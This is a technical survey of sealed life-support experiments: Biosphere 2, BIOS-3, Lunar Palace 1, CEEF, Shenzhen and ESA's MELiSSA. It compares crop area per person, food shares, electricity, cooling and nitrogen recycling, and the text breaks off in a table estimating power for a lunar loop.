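The planted farm covered 250 square metres for each member of the first crew and supplied about 81 per cent of their food. A full diet would have needed about 310 square metres per person, assuming that the extra land was equally productive and the crew still ate about 2,200 kilocalories a day. At 2,500 kilocalories, the area rises to about 340 square metres.

This is nearly nine times the 39 square metres that Bugbee and Salisbury's wheat needed at their lowest light level. Their wheat received about 35 moles of photons per square metre per day, against an average of about 20 in Biosphere 2, which accounts for a factor of 1.75. Biosphere 2's farm also yielded only about 0.36 kilocalories per mole of photons, against about 1.85 for their wheat, which accounts for the remaining factor of about five. Likely causes of this lower yield are pests, fodder crops, shaded corners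 and a varied diet that gave space to low-calorie vegetables. Carbon dioxide was probably not a cause, because it averaged 1,060 parts per million in June and 2,466 in December, close to or above the level in Bugbee and Salisbury's chambers.

Better growers could therefore use less land. Silverstone and Nelson expected the farm to feed ten people eventually, or one per 200 square metres, but no crew tried it. *Mars Base Zero* (2005) describes a greenhouse in Alaska where one man, Ray Collins, lived for 39 days. The project estimated from his stay that a later version would need 150 square metres of crops per person. That is half of Biosphere 2's figure, but it is based on a single short stay.

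The figure of 1,600 square metres includes all the area enclosed with the first crew, including the rainforest, savannah, marsh, ocean and desert. Whether to count these wild areas depends on what they did for the crew. A farm that grows a complete diet also makes enough oxygen, so in the long run the crew did not need a rainforest to breathe.

Most of the gas exchange in the wild areas had little to do with the crew. At NASA's rates, eight people breathe out about 8 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day, enough to raise its level in the building by about 30 parts per million. Nelson and colleagues recorded swings of 500 to 600 parts per million between day and night, as plants absorbed the gas in daylight and plants and soil released it after dark. The soils held about 540 tonnes of organic carbon, compared with 10 tonnes in living plants, so decay consumed far more oxygen than the crew did.

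The wild areas helped in smaller ways. They provided some fodder for the animals, and the crew could cut savannah grass so that its regrowth would remove carbon dioxide from the air. They also added air volume. The farm and living quarters held only about a third of the air outside the facility's lungs, so without the wild areas the crew's breathing would have changed the air's composition about three times as fast. A designer who wanted only to keep people alive could probably use tanks and machines instead.

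The total area should include more than crops, because people need somewhere to live and a sealed building needs some way to handle changes in pressure. With 310 square metres of farm, the existing 125 of living quarters, and lungs scaled to the smaller volume of air, the same design would need about 590 square metres per person. This is an engineering estimate for a building that does not exist. For farmland alone, 310 square metres is the more useful figure, though only as an upper limit.

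### Electricity, cooling and construction

Biosphere 2's *Energy and Water* gives the operator's figure for the average electrical load as 570 kilowatts, or 71 kilowatts for each of the eight people. It also gives annual use as 6 million kilowatt-hours for the biosphere and 5 million for the energy centre. These figures do not quite agree, because an average load of 570 kilowatts adds up to about 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, which matches the energy centre's figure but not the biosphere's.

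| Source and what it covers | Average load, kW | Per person for eight, kW |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, stated average load | 570 | 71 |
| Operator, annual use of the biosphere | 685 | 86 |
| Operator, biosphere and energy centre | 1,256 | 157 |
| Dempster, inside the enclosure | 700 | 88 |

The operator's figures therefore imply about 70 to 160 kilowatts per person, depending mostly on whether the energy centre is included. It should be, since nobody could have lived in the building without the centre's chillers and pumps.

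These figures describe later operation as a laboratory, when no crew lived there. The building was also no longer tightly sealed, and *The Legacy of Biosphere 2 for the Study of Biospherics* (Allen, Nelson and Alling) quotes a leak rate of 1 to 2 per cent a day after later alterations. *Preliminary Feasibility Study of a Hybrid Solar and Modular Pumped Storage Hydro* (Witt, Brink and colleagues, 2016) gives metered electricity use for 2015 of about 4.3 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 490 kilowatts. Daily use in July was nearly twice that in January.

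Dempster's figure is the best guide to power use in the crewed years, because he directed the building's systems engineering until 1994. He gives an average of 700 kilowatts inside the enclosure and a peak of 1,500, excluding the energy centre's consumption. If the ratio of the centre's consumption to the biosphere's was the same as it was later, the average total was about 160 kilowatts per person, the top of the operator's range. Fuel cost about $1 million a year, or $125,000 per person.

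Most of this energy was used to control temperature and humidity. Sunlight passes through the glass, and the leaves, soil and floor turn nearly all of it into heat. An ordinary greenhouse can be vented on a hot day, but a sealed one has to keep its air, so machines must carry the heat out. Dempster estimates that without cooling the building would have reached 65 °C on a bright summer day. According to a retrospective talk by Greg Stanley and Associates (2020), a power failure would begin to damage plants in 20 minutes.

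At its summer peak the building needed about 9.7 megawatts of cooling, or 1.2 megawatts per person. The energy centre removed this heat by evaporating an average of about 400,000 litres of water a day in cooling towers. That is 50,000 litres per person, more than 1,500 times what one person uses in a day by NASA's balance. The crew recycled almost all of their own water, but the cooling water came from outside and was not recovered.

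According to the same talk, construction cost around $200 million, or $25 million per person and about $16,000 per square metre of floor. Much of that money paid for an artificial ocean, a rainforest and research equipment, so the total is a poor guide to the price of a plain shelter.

The wild areas inflate the electricity figure too. In the operator's breakdown, the former farm wing accounts for about a third of peak cooling. If it also took a third of Dempster's 700 kilowatts, it used roughly 28 kilowatts per person. Lamps growing wheat at the yield of the best German trial would draw 5.6 kilowatts per person, plus power for cooling. At midday in summer, sunlight brought about 300 kilowatts of heat per person into the farm wing, because the farm was large and plants cannot use about half of the energy in sunlight. A smaller building in a milder climate might need much less power, but data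 from two crews in one desert building are not enough to estimate how much less.

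## Crewed experiments under electric light: BIOS-3 and Lunar Palace 1

Biosphere 2 used much of its energy to remove heat from sunlight entering through the glass. Research groups in Siberia, and later in Japan and China, instead sealed crews into much smaller rooms lit by lamps, so the amount of light each crop received could be controlled. Their crops took up between 23 and 75 square metres per person, compared with 250 in Biosphere 2.

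### Breathing with algae

The Soviet work began in Moscow in 1960 and 1961, when Yevgeny Shepelev and Gana Meleshko ran the first experiments in which people exchanged gases with *Chlorella*, a single-celled green alga. A second group started in 1961 at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. *Bios-3* (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997) is the main account of that group's work in English. Josef Gitelson and Genry Lisovsky helped run the project, and Frank Salisbury is the American plant scientist who grew wheat under bright light with Bugbee.

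The Krasnoyarsk group built its first system, Bios-1, in 1965. One person sat in a sealed cabin of 12 cubic metres, and ducts carried the air to a reactor holding 18 litres of *Chlorella*. The reactor spread the algae in a thin layer, exposing 8 square metres to three 6-kilowatt xenon lamps. This was enough to remove one person's carbon dioxide and supply their oxygen. At full power the lamps drew 18 kilowatts, about half as much as the lamps in NASA's crop chamber, which could also make one person's oxygen.

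Bios-1 was only about 20 per cent closed, because its water and food came from outside. By 1968 the group had raised closure to 80–85 per cent by recycling the water, but the person inside still ate stored food. *Chlorella*, like the bacteria that live on hydrogen, has the drawback of being mostly protein and nucleic acid. Gitelson and Lisovsky (2008) estimate in *Creation of Closed Ecological Life Support Systems* that it could provide only 5 to 10 per cent of a normal diet.

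The Moscow group met the same limit. *Higher Plants in a Biological Life Support System for Man* (Ivanova, Derendiayeva and colleagues, 1996) describes a system of algae and microbes that regenerated 90 per cent of the matter one person used but only 9 per cent of the food. The group then added 15 square metres of crops and a second person. The food share rose to 26 per cent by weight, or 19 per cent by calories, but total closure rose only to 92 per cent. Several wheat harvests contained almost no grain, although the plants grew well and produced plenty of oxygen, and the group never found the cause.

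In 1968 the Krasnoyarsk group connected a small plant chamber to the cabin and renamed the system Bios-2. Wheat or vegetables now did about a quarter of the air purification and algae the rest. Lisovsky found that crops sown in a staggered sequence could produce as much biomass as algae, and therefore as much oxygen, although researchers had assumed that algae were many times more productive. Because crops also provided food, the group designed its next system around them.

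### BIOS-3

The group finished BIOS-3 in 1972. It cost about a million roubles (then roughly $1 million), plus the group's own labour. It is an underground box of welded stainless steel, 14 metres long, 9 wide and 2.5 high, with a volume of 315 cubic metres. It is divided into four equal rooms that can be sealed off from one another. One room had three bedrooms, a kitchen, a lavatory and a work area, and the other three held algae or crops.

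Salisbury and colleagues report that BIOS-3 lost about 0.02 per cent of its air a day, or 7 to 10 per cent a year. This leak rate matched Biosphere 2's and was far lower than the Biosphere 2 team believed earlier chambers had achieved. Plants cleaned the air, and a catalytic filter burned off the remaining organic gases at 600 to 650 °C.

The Institute of Biophysics' *BIOS-3* counts ten closures with one to three people inside. Salisbury and colleagues describe three of them as full-scale experiments:

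| Winter | Crew | Length | Main purpose or set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | Two men and one woman | 6 months | Crops alone, then crops and algae |
| 1976–77 | Three men, one of whom left early | 4 months | Testing how much food the crops could supply |
| 1983–84 | Two men | 5 months | Crops in all three rooms, 63 m² in total |

In the first two months of the 1972–73 run, two rooms of crops made all the crew's oxygen but only about a fifth of their calories. The crew then closed one crop room and opened the algae room. An algae specialist replaced the agronomist, who came back for the last two months, so not everyone stayed for the full 180 days.

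### How much food the last crew grew

The 1983–84 run had the most growing area per person, 31.5 square metres. Wheat took up 39.6 of the total 63 square metres. Another 8.6 went to chufa, a sedge with oily tubers that supplied fat, and the rest to peas, potatoes and vegetables. The crew grew plants of several ages at once, so that the harvest and the oxygen supply stayed fairly even.

The wheat yielded about 12.5 grams of dry grain per square metre per day, close to the 13 the group had planned. Chufa yielded 14 grams instead of 26. The potatoes produced 22 grams of fresh food a day instead of 250, probably because the lamps never went off and potatoes need darkness to form tubers.

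Gitelson, Terskov and colleagues (1989) report in *Long-term experiments on man's stay in biological life-support system* that the crops received 130 watts of usable radiation per square metre, day and night. A joule of light from a xenon lamp contains about 4.6 micromoles of usable photons, so the crops received about 52 moles of photons per square metre per day. The wheat therefore produced 0.24 grams of grain per mole, about half as much as Bugbee and Salisbury's wheat at low light. At that yield, a person living on wheat alone would need 54 square metres.

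The crew also ate freeze-dried meat, which came in through an airlock once a month. Raising animals would have required growing far more crops. The group hardly considered a vegetarian diet because, according to Salisbury and colleagues, Siberians had to have meat.

Accounts of how much of the food came from inside disagree. Salisbury and colleagues give a daily balance for one crew member of BIOS-3:

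| Material | Used without recycling, g a day | Brought in with recycling, g a day |
|---|---|---|
| Food, dry | 924 | 208 |
| Oxygen | 1,283 | 0 |
| Drinking water | 5,133 | 0 |
| Washing water | 5,696 | 0 |
| Chemicals for the plants' nutrient solution | – | 350 |
| Salt, hygiene products and filter materials | 37.5 | 40.2 |

On these figures, the crops supplied 77 per cent of the dry food. Gitelson and Lisovsky give 93 per cent, but they may have counted only plant foods.

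The 1983–84 harvest suggests a lower share. Wheat, chufa and peas yielded 642 grams of dry food a day, or 321 grams for each man, and the vegetables were mostly water. At ordinary calorie values, the whole harvest supplied about 1,400 kilocalories per person per day, or 56 per cent of a 2,500-kilocalorie diet. The balance sheet's figures also seem high for one person, since its oxygen use is 50 per cent higher than NASA's figure. It may describe another run or an unusually large diet.

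The crew's weights stayed within 830 grams of their starting values, so they ate enough. By a cautious estimate, 31.5 square metres supplied between half and three quarters of a person's food. Salisbury and colleagues calculate that a full diet including home-raised animal products would take 56 square metres.

### Waste and fertiliser

The largest import in the balance sheet is chemicals for the nutrient solution, which outweigh the imported food. BIOS-3 used 350 grams per person per day, or about 128 kilograms a year, well above the 90 kilograms that Wheeler estimates is needed to grow a full diet. It used so much because it returned few minerals to the crops.

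The crew dried their faeces and stored them. In the last run they added urine to the wheat's nutrient solution, but not to the root crops' solution, which would have touched the edible parts. They burned straw and other inedible plant matter, which returned its carbon to the air as carbon dioxide, but did not put the ash back into the solution. As a result, the system retained only about 20 per cent of its minerals and 40 per cent of its nitrogen.

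The Krasnoyarsk group calls materials that the system cannot reuse "deadlock substances". Many of those in BIOS-3 could have been recovered with more equipment. The group later showed that soaking plant waste in water extracts many of its minerals, and that acid could recover more from ash and dried faeces, though the system would then need a supply of acid.

Gitelson and colleagues put total closure in the 1983–84 run at 91 per cent, but the balance sheet implies 95 per cent because it counts nearly 11 kilograms of recycled water. The system lost four fifths of its minerals, which a permanent colony would have to keep replacing, and this loss is not apparent from either figure.

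### The same light from modern lamps

Each of the three crop rooms had twenty 6-kilowatt xenon lamps, for a total of 360 kilowatts. The whole facility needed about 400 kilowatts, or 133 per person for a crew of three and 200 for a crew of two. The Institute of Biophysics describes the lamps as "20 kW xenon lamps", which is probably a mistake for twenty 6-kilowatt lamps.

A hydroelectric station 30 kilometres away on the Yenisei river supplied the power, and river water carried away the heat. Each lamp hung inside a water-cooled glass jacket. Even so, the highest light settings warmed the air to between 27 and 30 °C, too hot for wheat and many other crops.

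Very little of the electricity reached the plants as usable light. At 130 watts per square metre, 63 square metres of crops received

130 × 63 = 8,190 watts,

or about 2 per cent of 400 kilowatts. Xenon lamps emit much of their energy as infrared, and some of the visible light would have landed on the walls and jackets. The lamps may also have run below full power, since they could deliver about 60 per cent more light at their normal voltage than Gitelson and colleagues report for this run. The figure of 200 kilowatts per person is therefore safer as a measure of the equipment installed than of the electricity consumed.

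LEDs could provide the same light for far less. The crops received about 598 micromoles of photons per square metre per second. With a lamp that emits 4.2 micromoles per joule, the power for two people is

598 × 63 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 9,000 watts,

or 4.5 kilowatts each. This assumes that every photon lands on a leaf. If a quarter of them miss, or if the builder uses cheaper lamps with an efficacy of about 3.1, the figure rises to about 6 kilowatts per person. A chiller that removes three or four joules of heat for each joule of electricity would add 1.5 to 2 kilowatts.

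This engineering estimate covers only the crops that BIOS-3 grew, which did not provide a complete diet. If they supplied 1,400 kilocalories per person, growing 2,500 at the same yields would take 8 to 11 kilowatts of lighting. Wheat from the best recent German trial needs only 5.6 kilowatts, but BIOS-3 also grew low-calorie vegetables, and some of its crops did badly in constant light.

### Lunar Palace 1

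In the 2010s, China built two lamp-lit facilities. One, Lunar Palace 1, is at Beihang University in Beijing, where Hong Liu leads the project. In its first long run, from February to May 2014, three people lived there for 105 days. *How to Establish a Bioregenerative Life Support System* reports that the crew recycled their oxygen and water and grew 55 per cent of their food.

The crew in that run had 69 square metres of crops, or 23 each, which was close to the minimum area needed to maintain their air. According to *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*, the plants could not absorb all the carbon dioxide from three men but could absorb it from one man and two women. In the next experiment, the men used 2,200 to 2,600 kilocalories a day and the women 1,400 to 1,800, a difference large enough to affect how much growing area a crew needs.

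The team then enlarged the facility for a 370-day experiment, Lunar Palace 365. It now has a living area, two plant rooms and a total floor area of 160 square metres. *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support* gives the size of each plant room as 10 by 6 metres. The crops grew on three levels with a combined area of 120 square metres, which equals the floor area of the two rooms, so the stacking only made up for the space taken by aisles and equipment.

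Two groups, each with two men and two women, took turns living in Lunar Palace 1. The first group entered on 10 May 2017 and stayed 60 days, the second stayed 200, and the first then returned for 110. They grew 35 kinds of plant: five staple crops, 29 vegetables and one fruit.

Lunar Palace 1 reused much more of its waste than BIOS-3. The crew put most of the straw into a fermenter with their faeces, and microbes broke down about 400 grams of dry waste a day. This released about 670 grams of carbon dioxide for the plants, roughly a sixth of what four people exhale. The crew grew mushrooms on some of the remaining straw. They fed the used mushroom compost, fermented straw and old vegetable leaves to yellow mealworms (beetle larvae), which they ate for protein.

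Fu and colleagues report that the system recovered 99.7 per cent of the urine and 67 per cent of the solid waste. Some of the fermented residue became a growing medium. The crew stored the rest, along with the solids left from distilling the urine.

The system regenerated all the oxygen and water, and the crops supplied all the plant food. It produced 73 per cent of the crew's food by dry weight, or 83 per cent by fresh weight, since the vegetables grown inside contain a lot of water. Seasonings and animal products presumably made up most of the rest, with mealworms replacing only part of the meat.

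The diet was also small, averaging about 2,070 kilocalories per person per day, because the crews were young and half of them were women. If the crops supplied 73 per cent of the calories as well as of the dry weight, 30 square metres produced about 1,510 kilocalories a day. A full 2,500-kilocalorie diet would then take about 50 square metres, the same as Wheeler's estimate. The true area is probably somewhat larger, because meat and fat contain more calories per gram than most crops.

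### Electricity in Lunar Palace 1

The team does not appear to have published a measured figure for the facility's electricity use, but its lighting schedule allows an estimate. One plant room had light around the clock at 300 to 800 micromoles per square metre per second. The other had light for twelve hours a day at 250 to 800. Assuming that each room held half of the crops and that the average light was at the middle of each range, the lamps supplied

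60 × 550 + 60 × 525 × ½ = 48,750 micromoles per second,

averaged over the day. The power this takes depends on the lamps:

| Lamp efficacy, micromoles per joule | Average lighting power, kW | Per person, kW | Per person over the full range of light, kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (the best LEDs of 2014) | 28.7 | 7.2 | 3.8–10.6 |
| 4.2 (the best lamp now on sale) | 11.6 | 2.9 | 1.5–4.3 |

These figures are estimates for lighting alone, and they would be higher if some of the light missed the plants. The real facility also ran fans, pumps, a urine still and cooling equipment.

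With the best lamp, growing enough crops to supply 2,500 kilocalories a day would take about 4.8 kilowatts of lighting per person. That is within the range calculated for wheat, even though this crew grew a varied diet in a working habitat. By the same estimate, the crops produced about 1.4 kilocalories per mole of photons, four times as much as Biosphere 2's farm and about three quarters as much as Bugbee and Salisbury's wheat at low light.

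### Larger gardens in Japan and Shenzhen

Japan's Closed Ecology Experiment Facilities, or CEEF, came closest to supplying all of a crew's food. Its builders mainly wanted to trace how radioactive carbon moves through an ecosystem. Two people and two goats lived there with 23 crops, including rice, soybeans, peanuts and sugar beet, on about 150 square metres.

*Carbon Flow in an Artificial Ecosystem Comprised of Crew, Goats and Crops* (2006) reports that the crops supplied 34 per cent of the people's food in the first one-week run in 2005 and 81 per cent in the next two. In three two-week runs in 2006, the share reached 92 to 95 per cent. The longest run, in 2007, lasted four weeks (Tako, Masuda and colleagues, *Outline of Material Circulation*, 2009). In that year's longer runs, the crops supplied more than 90 per cent of the food for both the people and the goats, according to Tako's *Circulation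 of waste materials, water, CO2, and O2, and production of food*.

Four weeks is too short to test a farm, because rice takes months to ripen. The crew ate from plants that had mostly grown before they arrived, and anything they sowed would have been ready to eat only after they left. CEEF burned faeces, urine and crop waste to recover carbon dioxide but did not recover the nitrogen, according to *Development of Nitrogen Recycling Strategies for Bioregenerative Life Support Systems in Space*, so its crops depended on fertiliser from outside.

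The second Chinese facility is in Shenzhen, where the China Astronaut Research and Training Center sealed in three men and one woman for 180 days in 2016. *Overview of Human-Environment Interactions Study in 180-Day Integrated Experiment* (Pan, Xiong and Li, 2017) gives its size as 370 square metres and 1,049 cubic metres, more than twice that of Lunar Palace 1. The crew grew 25 crops on about 260 square metres, but they supplied only 55 per cent of its food.

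Water was easy to supply because the plants gave off far more than the crews used. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) report in *Water management in a controlled ecological life support system* that the Shenzhen system condensed about 917 litres a day, more than 98 per cent of it from the plants. The four people needed only 51 litres of that for drinking and washing. In Lunar Palace 1, the plants gave off almost ten times as much water as the crew used.

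The cabins in the Shenzhen experiment may not have been completely sealed. *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation* notes that operators ventilated a cabin when its oxygen fell below 19 per cent or its carbon dioxide below 500 parts per million. The incoming air could have come from other cabins or from outside.

The table below compares the runs. The last column gives the area each crew would have needed to grow its whole diet at the same productivity, calculated by dividing the actual area by the food share.

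| Run | People | Days | Crop area per person, m² | Food grown inside | Area for the whole diet, m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, 1983–84 | 2 | About 150 | 31.5 | 56–77% | 41–56 |
| CEEF, 2007 | 2 | 28 | 75 | Over 90% | Up to 83 |
| Lunar Palace 1, 2014 | 3 | 105 | 23 | 55% | 42 |
| Shenzhen, 2016 | 4 | 180 | 65 | 55% | 118 |
| Lunar Palace 1, 2017–18 | 4 | 370 | 30 | 73% | 41 |

The shares in the last column are only a rough guide, because some are by dry weight and others may not be, the crews ate different amounts, and CEEF's crops also fed goats. The largest crop area per person is less than half of Biosphere 2's 310 square metres. The Shenzhen crew had more than twice the crop area per person of the Lunar Palace 365 crew but grew a smaller share of their food, so yields and the choice of crops matter as much as space.

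None of these crews lived for a year entirely on food produced inside. Lunar Palace 365 lasted 370 days, but nobody stayed for all of it. The first group spent 170 days inside over two stays, and the second spent 200. If imported food supplied 27 per cent of the calories, it provided about 830,000 kilocalories in total, about as much energy as 220 kilograms of dry wheat.

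## A pilot plant that separates each recycling step: MELiSSA

In the European Space Agency (ESA) project MELiSSA, the Micro-Ecological Life Support System Alternative, researchers divide an ecosystem into separate reactors, study each one alone and then join them a few at a time. By contrast, the BIOS-3 and Lunar Palace 1 teams sealed people in with their crops and measured how much the whole system recycled. Nobody has lived in the joined MELiSSA reactors yet, but the researchers have studied in detail how to turn human waste into plant nutrients, a step that the BIOS-3 team hardly attempted.

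### Why the reactors are separate

The French company Matra and two Belgian institutions started MELiSSA in 1987. ESA now manages it for 16 partners, according to Audas (2025), in *MELiSSA Project*, the agency's strategy to 2040. MELiSSA is modelled on a lake, where bacteria break down dead matter, and algae and plants take up what the bacteria release. These steps all happen in the same water in a lake, which makes them hard to predict or correct. ESA's *Closed Loop Compartments* explains that separating the steps into compartments simplifies the system's behaviour and allows a "deterministic engineering approach", in which known inputs lead to predictable outputs.

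Several of the compartments hold only one or two known species, under conditions that suit them. This lets engineers write equations for each compartment, which a computer can use to adjust the light, flow or acidity. The microbes do not necessarily work better this way. According to *Development of Nitrogen Recycling Strategies for Bioregenerative Life Support Systems in Space*, a known pair of bacteria converts ammonium no better than the mixed community in ordinary sewage sludge, and copes less well with disturbances.

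Separating the steps requires more equipment. *Life Support System Sizing* (Duatis, Guirado and colleagues, 2009) lists the valves, pumps, sensors and other parts in the pilot plant's designs. The four microbial reactors need 345 of these parts, including 166 for the first reactor. The lines between reactors also need fine filters to keep one culture from contaminating the next.

Separating the steps also removes balances that a lake maintains by itself. The project studies crops in a sealed plant chamber in Naples, which has no crew to breathe the oxygen the plants make. Mazzoleni and Paille (2025), in *Oxygen Separation Technology for the PaCMAN PCU*, report that oxygen can build up past a safety threshold, and staff then have to open the chamber. Engineers are now building a device to remove the excess.

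### The loop, step by step

| Compartment | Organisms | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Heat-loving bacteria, without oxygen | Faeces, crop waste, paper | Carbon dioxide, fatty acids, ammonium, minerals |
| II | Purple bacteria (*Rhodospirillum rubrum*) | Fatty acids, light | Bacterial cells, ammonium |
| III | *Nitrosomonas europaea* and *Nitrobacter winogradskyi* | Ammonium, oxygen | Nitrate |
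| IVa | Cyanobacteria (*Limnospira indica*, sold as spirulina) | Carbon dioxide, nitrate, light | Oxygen, food |
| IVb | Crops | Carbon dioxide, nutrients, light | Oxygen, food, clean water |
| V | Crew | Oxygen, food, water | Carbon dioxide, urine, faeces |

The first compartment limits how much solid waste the loop can recycle, because anything its bacteria fail to break down never reaches the other compartments. Operators keep it acidic to prevent the bacteria from making methane, which is flammable and carries carbon out of the loop. Recovering that carbon would take two more reactors.

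Compartment II removes the fatty acids, which would otherwise interfere with the bacteria in compartment III. It uses purple bacteria, which get their energy from light, so it needs lamps. In the version of the loop that Audas describes, a microbial electrolysis cell has replaced the purple bacteria. Bacteria in the cell pass electrons to an electrode and turn the fatty acids entirely into carbon dioxide, which the crops can use.

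Two photosynthetic compartments follow, one for cyanobacteria and one for crops. The cyanobacteria respond quickly when the crew needs more oxygen, and people already eat them, but they are too rich in protein to be a staple, so crops supply a more normal diet. ESA's *Compartment IV* lists the eight crops that the project began with: wheat, tomato, potato, soybean, rice, spinach, onion and lettuce.

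### One person's nitrogen

A person excretes between 7 and 16 grams of nitrogen a day in urine, about 85 per cent of all the nitrogen that a life-support system could recover. Most of it is in urea. Suppose the amount is 12 grams, which corresponds to about 26 grams of urea. Bacteria first split the urea into ammonium:

CO(NH₂)₂ + 3 H₂O → 2 NH₄⁺ + HCO₃⁻ + OH⁻

Crops can use some ammonium, but too much harms them, and it easily turns into ammonia gas, which is toxic to the crew. The two species in compartment III therefore convert it to nitrate. *Nitrosomonas* makes nitrite, and *Nitrobacter* turns the nitrite into nitrate:

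2 NH₄⁺ + 3 O₂ → 2 NO₂⁻ + 4 H⁺ + 2 H₂O

2 NO₂⁻ + O₂ → 2 NO₃⁻

Oxidizing each gram of nitrogen takes about 4.6 grams of oxygen, so treating one person's urine uses 55 grams a day, equal to 6 to 7 per cent of the oxygen that person uses in breathing. If oxygen runs short, the second reaction can fail and leave nitrite, which is poisonous to plants and people.

The pilot plant's reactor for this step holds 7 litres. It ran for 4.8 years and converted 95 to 100 per cent of the ammonium. In later tests it handled up to about 10 grams of nitrogen a day, close to what one person excretes.

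Those tests used a prepared ammonium solution instead of urine, because neither species can split urea. Stored urine can take more than a month to break down on its own, so researchers have tried adding a third kind of bacterium to split the urea. When urine made up 5 per cent of the liquid, the mixture split all the urea and turned about 94 per cent of the nitrogen into nitrate. At 10 per cent urine, it split only 66 per cent of the urea and turned 35 per cent of the nitrogen into nitrate. At 5 per cent, each litre of urine becomes 20 litres of liquid, which a habitat would have to pump and filter.

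The conversion also releases acid. By the equations above, neutralising the acid from a day's 12 grams of nitrogen would take roughly 50 grams of potassium hydroxide. Plants and cyanobacteria that feed on nitrate make their surroundings more alkaline, so in a lake the two effects would partly cancel out. The pilot plant keeps the organisms apart, so it doses each reactor separately with acid and base.

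Most of the nitrate then goes into food. The cyanobacteria need about 0.1 grams of nitrogen for each gram they grow, so 12 grams would support about 120 grams of dry cells a day. Growing these would release only 170 to 200 grams of oxygen, less than a quarter of what one person needs. Producing all of a person's oxygen this way would take about 50 grams of nitrogen a day and yield roughly half a kilogram of dry cells, far more than anyone could eat, so the surplus would have to go back to compartment I. Crops contain less protein, so they produce more oxygen from the same amount of nitrogen.

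Urine does not supply the other nutrients in the proportions plants need. Its ratio of nitrogen to potassium is 11.7 by number of atoms, against 3.1 in a standard solution for lettuce, and it contains a lot of salt. In *Lettuce growth response to increased sodium chloride and reduced potassium concentrations*, Pellegri, Pannico and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of high salt and low potassium in the Naples chamber, growing ten lettuces at a time for 28 days. They chose a salt level at which the leaves should remove sodium as fast as urine would add it, and found no significant loss of weight. Cutting potassium from 4.8 to 0.5 millimoles per litre reduced the dry weight of the shoots by 20 per cent. The results are tentative because two runs with the standard solution also differed considerably.

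By those ratios, urine that supplies 12 grams of nitrogen a day supplies about 8 grams too little potassium. The shortfall is about 3 kilograms per person per year, which is small compared with the 128 kilograms of fertiliser chemicals that BIOS-3 used. Returning crop waste to the loop would supply some of the missing potassium. Phosphorus may be harder to recover because it can settle out as a solid in many parts of the equipment.

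### Tests with rats

The project joins its reactors at a pilot plant on the campus of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. Rats take the place of the crew. Audas lists the combinations that the plant completed between 2015 and 2023:

| Years | Compartments joined | Connection | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Cyanobacteria and rats | Gas | About a year |
| 2017–18 | Nitrifying reactor and cyanobacteria | Liquid | 276 days |
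| 2017–18 | Nitrifying reactor, cyanobacteria and rats | Liquid between the first two, gas between the last two | 110 days |
| 2020–21 | The same three | Liquid as before, gas among all three | About nine months |
| 2023 | Crops and rats | Gas | Not stated |
| 2023 | Cyanobacteria, crops and rats | Gas | Not stated |

*Integration of Nitrifying, Photosynthetic and Animal Compartments at the MELiSSA Pilot Plant* (Garcia-Gragera, Arnau and colleagues, 2021) describes the 110-day run. Three rats lived in a 1,550-litre isolator, and a pump circulated their air through an 83-litre reactor of cyanobacteria. The researchers replaced the rats with three new ones each time they changed the flow of liquid.

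The control system adjusted the lamps to keep the oxygen at a set level, which the researchers changed from 21 per cent to 19, then to 20 and back to 21. At each setting the oxygen stayed within 0.04 percentage points of the target, rising and falling slightly as the rats slept and woke. Raising the oxygen by one point took 8 to 20 hours. To lower it by two points, the system switched off the lamps and let the rats consume the excess, which took 20 to 30 hours.

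The run also tested how a fault in one reactor affects the next. On day 60, after staff had removed excess bacteria from the nitrifying reactor, it no longer converted all its ammonium and sent nitrite to the cyanobacteria, which slowed their photosynthesis. The control system turned the lamps up to full power for two or three hours, and the rats' oxygen held steady. The nitrifying reactor recovered within six days.

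Much of the loop remained open. The rats ate bought feed, and nothing recycled their waste. Staff collected the cyanobacteria but did not feed them to the rats, and the nitrifying reactor received bottled oxygen as well as the prepared ammonium. Carbon dioxide in the isolator was mostly between 1.2 and 1.6 per cent, which is safe for rats but well above the researchers' limit of 0.5 per cent for people.

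The rats also needed far less oxygen than a person does: 1.5 to 2.1 grams an hour, or 4 to 6 per cent as much. The reactor's highest steady output in earlier tests was about 8 per cent of one person's needs. Its 350 halogen lamps, rated at 7 kilowatts in total, ran at about 30 per cent of full brightness. If their power fell in proportion, the same equipment would need 34 to 45 kilowatts to supply one person's oxygen, about as much as the lamps in NASA's crop chamber. That figure is high mainly because of the choice of lamp, since halogen lamps turn most of their electricity into heat.

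In the 2020–21 tests, the cyanobacteria supplied the nitrifying reactor with oxygen as well. *MELiSSA Pilot Plant Integration and Future Perspectives*, by Gòdia, Arnau and colleagues, reports that raising the flow of liquid from 20 to 50 litres a day thinned the culture, so its cells shaded one another less. The average light it needed fell by about half, from 157 to 81 watts per square metre. In a second series, a larger supply of ammonium raised the light requirement from 115 to 165 watts per square metre. At the highest supply, the nitrifying bacteria needed about 46 grams of oxygen a day, as much as three rats use.

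The 2023 tests added a chamber with 5 square metres of crops. By Wheeler's rule of thumb, that area produces about a quarter of one person's oxygen. With the cyanobacteria's 8 per cent, the pilot plant could supply roughly a third of a person's oxygen, although its designers intend it to supply all of it and at least 20 per cent of the food. In the tests, high carbon dioxide reduced the crops' oxygen production and very bright light damaged the cyanobacteria's ability to photosynthesise, which limits how the two can be run together.

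The next step is to join four compartments: the nitrifying reactor, the cyanobacteria, the crops and the rats. The MELiSSA Pilot Plant (2023) describes connecting them for both gas and liquid as its current work. A conference summary by Gòdia reports that the system ran reliably for several months at a time and that the change to human urine is in progress, but it gives no figures for oxygen, food or closure.

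The project had earlier aimed to support a human crew by 2020 to 2025, but in May 2025 Audas still listed this as a later ambition. On the nine-step scale that space agencies use to rate a technology's readiness, the cyanobacteria reactor planned for spaceflight stood at 4 and the urine reactor at 3. None of the combinations up to 2023 included the two compartments that process solid waste, and a complete computer simulation of them is one of the project's long-term goals. Complete recycling with a human crew has therefore not been demonstrated.

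### A design for four people on the Moon

Duatis and colleagues used the pilot plant's equipment lists to estimate the mass and power demand of a loop for four people on the Moon. One version grows 5 per cent of the diet as cyanobacteria. The other adds 145 square metres of crops and grows 40 per cent of the diet.

| | 5% of the diet | 40% of the diet |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power, kW | 55 | 316 |
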